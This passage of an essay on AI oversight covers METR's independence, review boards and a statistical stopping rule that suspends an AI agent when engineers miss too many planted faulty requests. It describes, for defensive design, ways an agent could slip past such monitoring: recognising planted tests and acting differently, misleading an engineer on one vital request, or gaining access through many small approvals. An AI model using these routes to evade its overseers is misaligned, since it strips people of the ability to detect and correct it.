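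In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants METR, and that METR isn't independent. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is right about authority. This is the biggest difference between these evaluators and the bank supervisors to whom Anthropic's chief executive compared them, because bank supervisors get their authority from the state. But evaluators can still have some influence by publishing their findings. According to NPR, METR's November report led to calls for new regulation.

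None of the four projects at OpenAI, as announced, is designed to measure whether models are changing the judgment of the company's own staff. Transluce comes closest, because it will check whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulative behaviour in models. But those tests examine what a model does, and don't show whether the engineers who read its messages every day now approve things they would once have refused. An evaluator inside the company would be well placed to investigate that.

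### Can a board be influenced?

Review boards have always depended on documents written to win their approval. The GAO got its invented gel past one board without help from AI. If a company's AI agents now draft the risk assessment, summarise the test results and answer the board's questions, they can influence the board just as they can influence the engineer. The board has more time than she does, but it may know less about what the documents leave out.

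Outside evaluators have a version of this problem too. They can't read a large number of transcripts in six weeks without software to search and summarise them, and that software is increasingly an AI model. If it misses the same things as the model under examination, or relies too much on that model's account of events, the evaluators could publish a misleading report in good faith.

Bard points out that American boards must approve in advance everything researchers show to potential participants, but an AI system that adapts to each person as it talks has no fixed text to approve. It might, for instance, appear as a famous scientist to one person and as a film star to another. Bard concludes that the United States should ban persuasive AI from obtaining consent to research. That ban is reasonable for consent forms, because people can explain them without persuasive AI. A similar ban for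 overseers would rule out almost any agent that can explain its own requests, so a board would have to approve limits and test results instead of wording. It could, for example, allow messages of up to 150 words that answer the engineer's questions, provided that engineers perform well enough in tests when they read them.

A board that monitors AI influence might be safest if it reads very little. A drug trial's monitoring committee needs to know how many people have died in each group, not why the drug's inventor thinks it ought to work. A board for AI influence could likewise receive a few numbers, in a format it chose before the AI agent came into use, from people who don't work with the agent. It would not see the agent's messages or discuss the results with any AI system before it voted. Somebody could still falsify the numbers, but auditors know how to look for that kind of cheating.

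### A stopping rule for overseers

Suppose outsiders plant 100 faulty requests a month among a company's ordinary ones. Before the agent arrived, its engineers missed 10 of them in an average month. If each fault has a separate 10% chance of getting past them, the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

The company and its board agree in advance that the agent loses its power to make changes if misses ever reach 19, which is three standard deviations above the average (10 + 3 × 3).

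If nothing has changed, the engineers will reach 19 misses by chance in about 0.46% of months, or about once every 18 years. The chances of a halt when something has changed are as follows.

| True share of faults missed | Expected misses | Chance of a halt in any one month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 10 | 0.5% |
| 15% | 15 | 16% |
| 20% | 20 | 64% |
| 25% | 25 | 94% |

The rule is good at catching large effects. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training a model on approval cut people's objections to wrong answers by a quarter or more. These engineers normally catch 90 faults. If they caught a quarter fewer, they would miss about 32, and the rule would almost certainly halt the agent in the first month. It would do so whether the agent was hiding facts, overwhelming the engineers with claims or using a method no psychologist could explain.

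Small effects can go unnoticed for months. If the engineers now miss 15% of faults, the monthly rule has only about an even chance of detecting this within four months. A rule that combines the four months is more likely to detect it. Over that period, the engineers would be expected to miss 40 of 400 faults, with a standard deviation of 6, so a limit three standard deviations higher would be 58. At a true rate of 15%, they would miss about 60 and reach that limit more than 60% of the time. The company could use both rules, though this would produce slightly more false alarms.

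The baseline has to stay fixed, because if the company recalculated its normal rate every month from recent results, engineers could drift from 10 misses to 30 over two years without any month counting as unusual. The standard deviation of 3 is an assumption. Engineers have bad weeks in which they miss several faults, so the company should calculate the figure from its own records before it relies on the rule.

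The engineers could reach 19 misses without any influence from the agent, because they are tired or new, or because the outsiders have become better at hiding faults. To check, the company could give a second group of engineers the same requests without the agent's explanations, as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo. If only the engineers who read the explanations start missing more faults, the explanations are probably the cause. The agent should remain suspended during this test, because the main point of a stopping rule is to act before anyone can explain the result.

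Averages can hide an influence that affects only a few people. Suppose ten engineers each get ten of the planted faults, and the agent completely wins over one engineer without influencing the rest. She misses all ten of hers, and the others together miss about nine. The total is about 19, so the rule would catch this only a little over half the time. Checking each engineer separately would reveal it, because she would miss ten faults when she normally misses one in ten.

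Other gaps are harder to close. The agent might recognise the planted requests and behave differently, and the outsiders can plant only the kinds of fault they think of. An agent that misled an engineer about one vital request in a year would hardly affect the count of misses. If it gained too much access through a hundred separate approvals, each sound on its own, there would be no misses to count.

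The rule also requires many decisions with known right answers. Engineers and raters make such decisions every day, but a committee that votes on four new models a year would take 25 years to make a hundred decisions, and nobody could slip in a fake model as a test.
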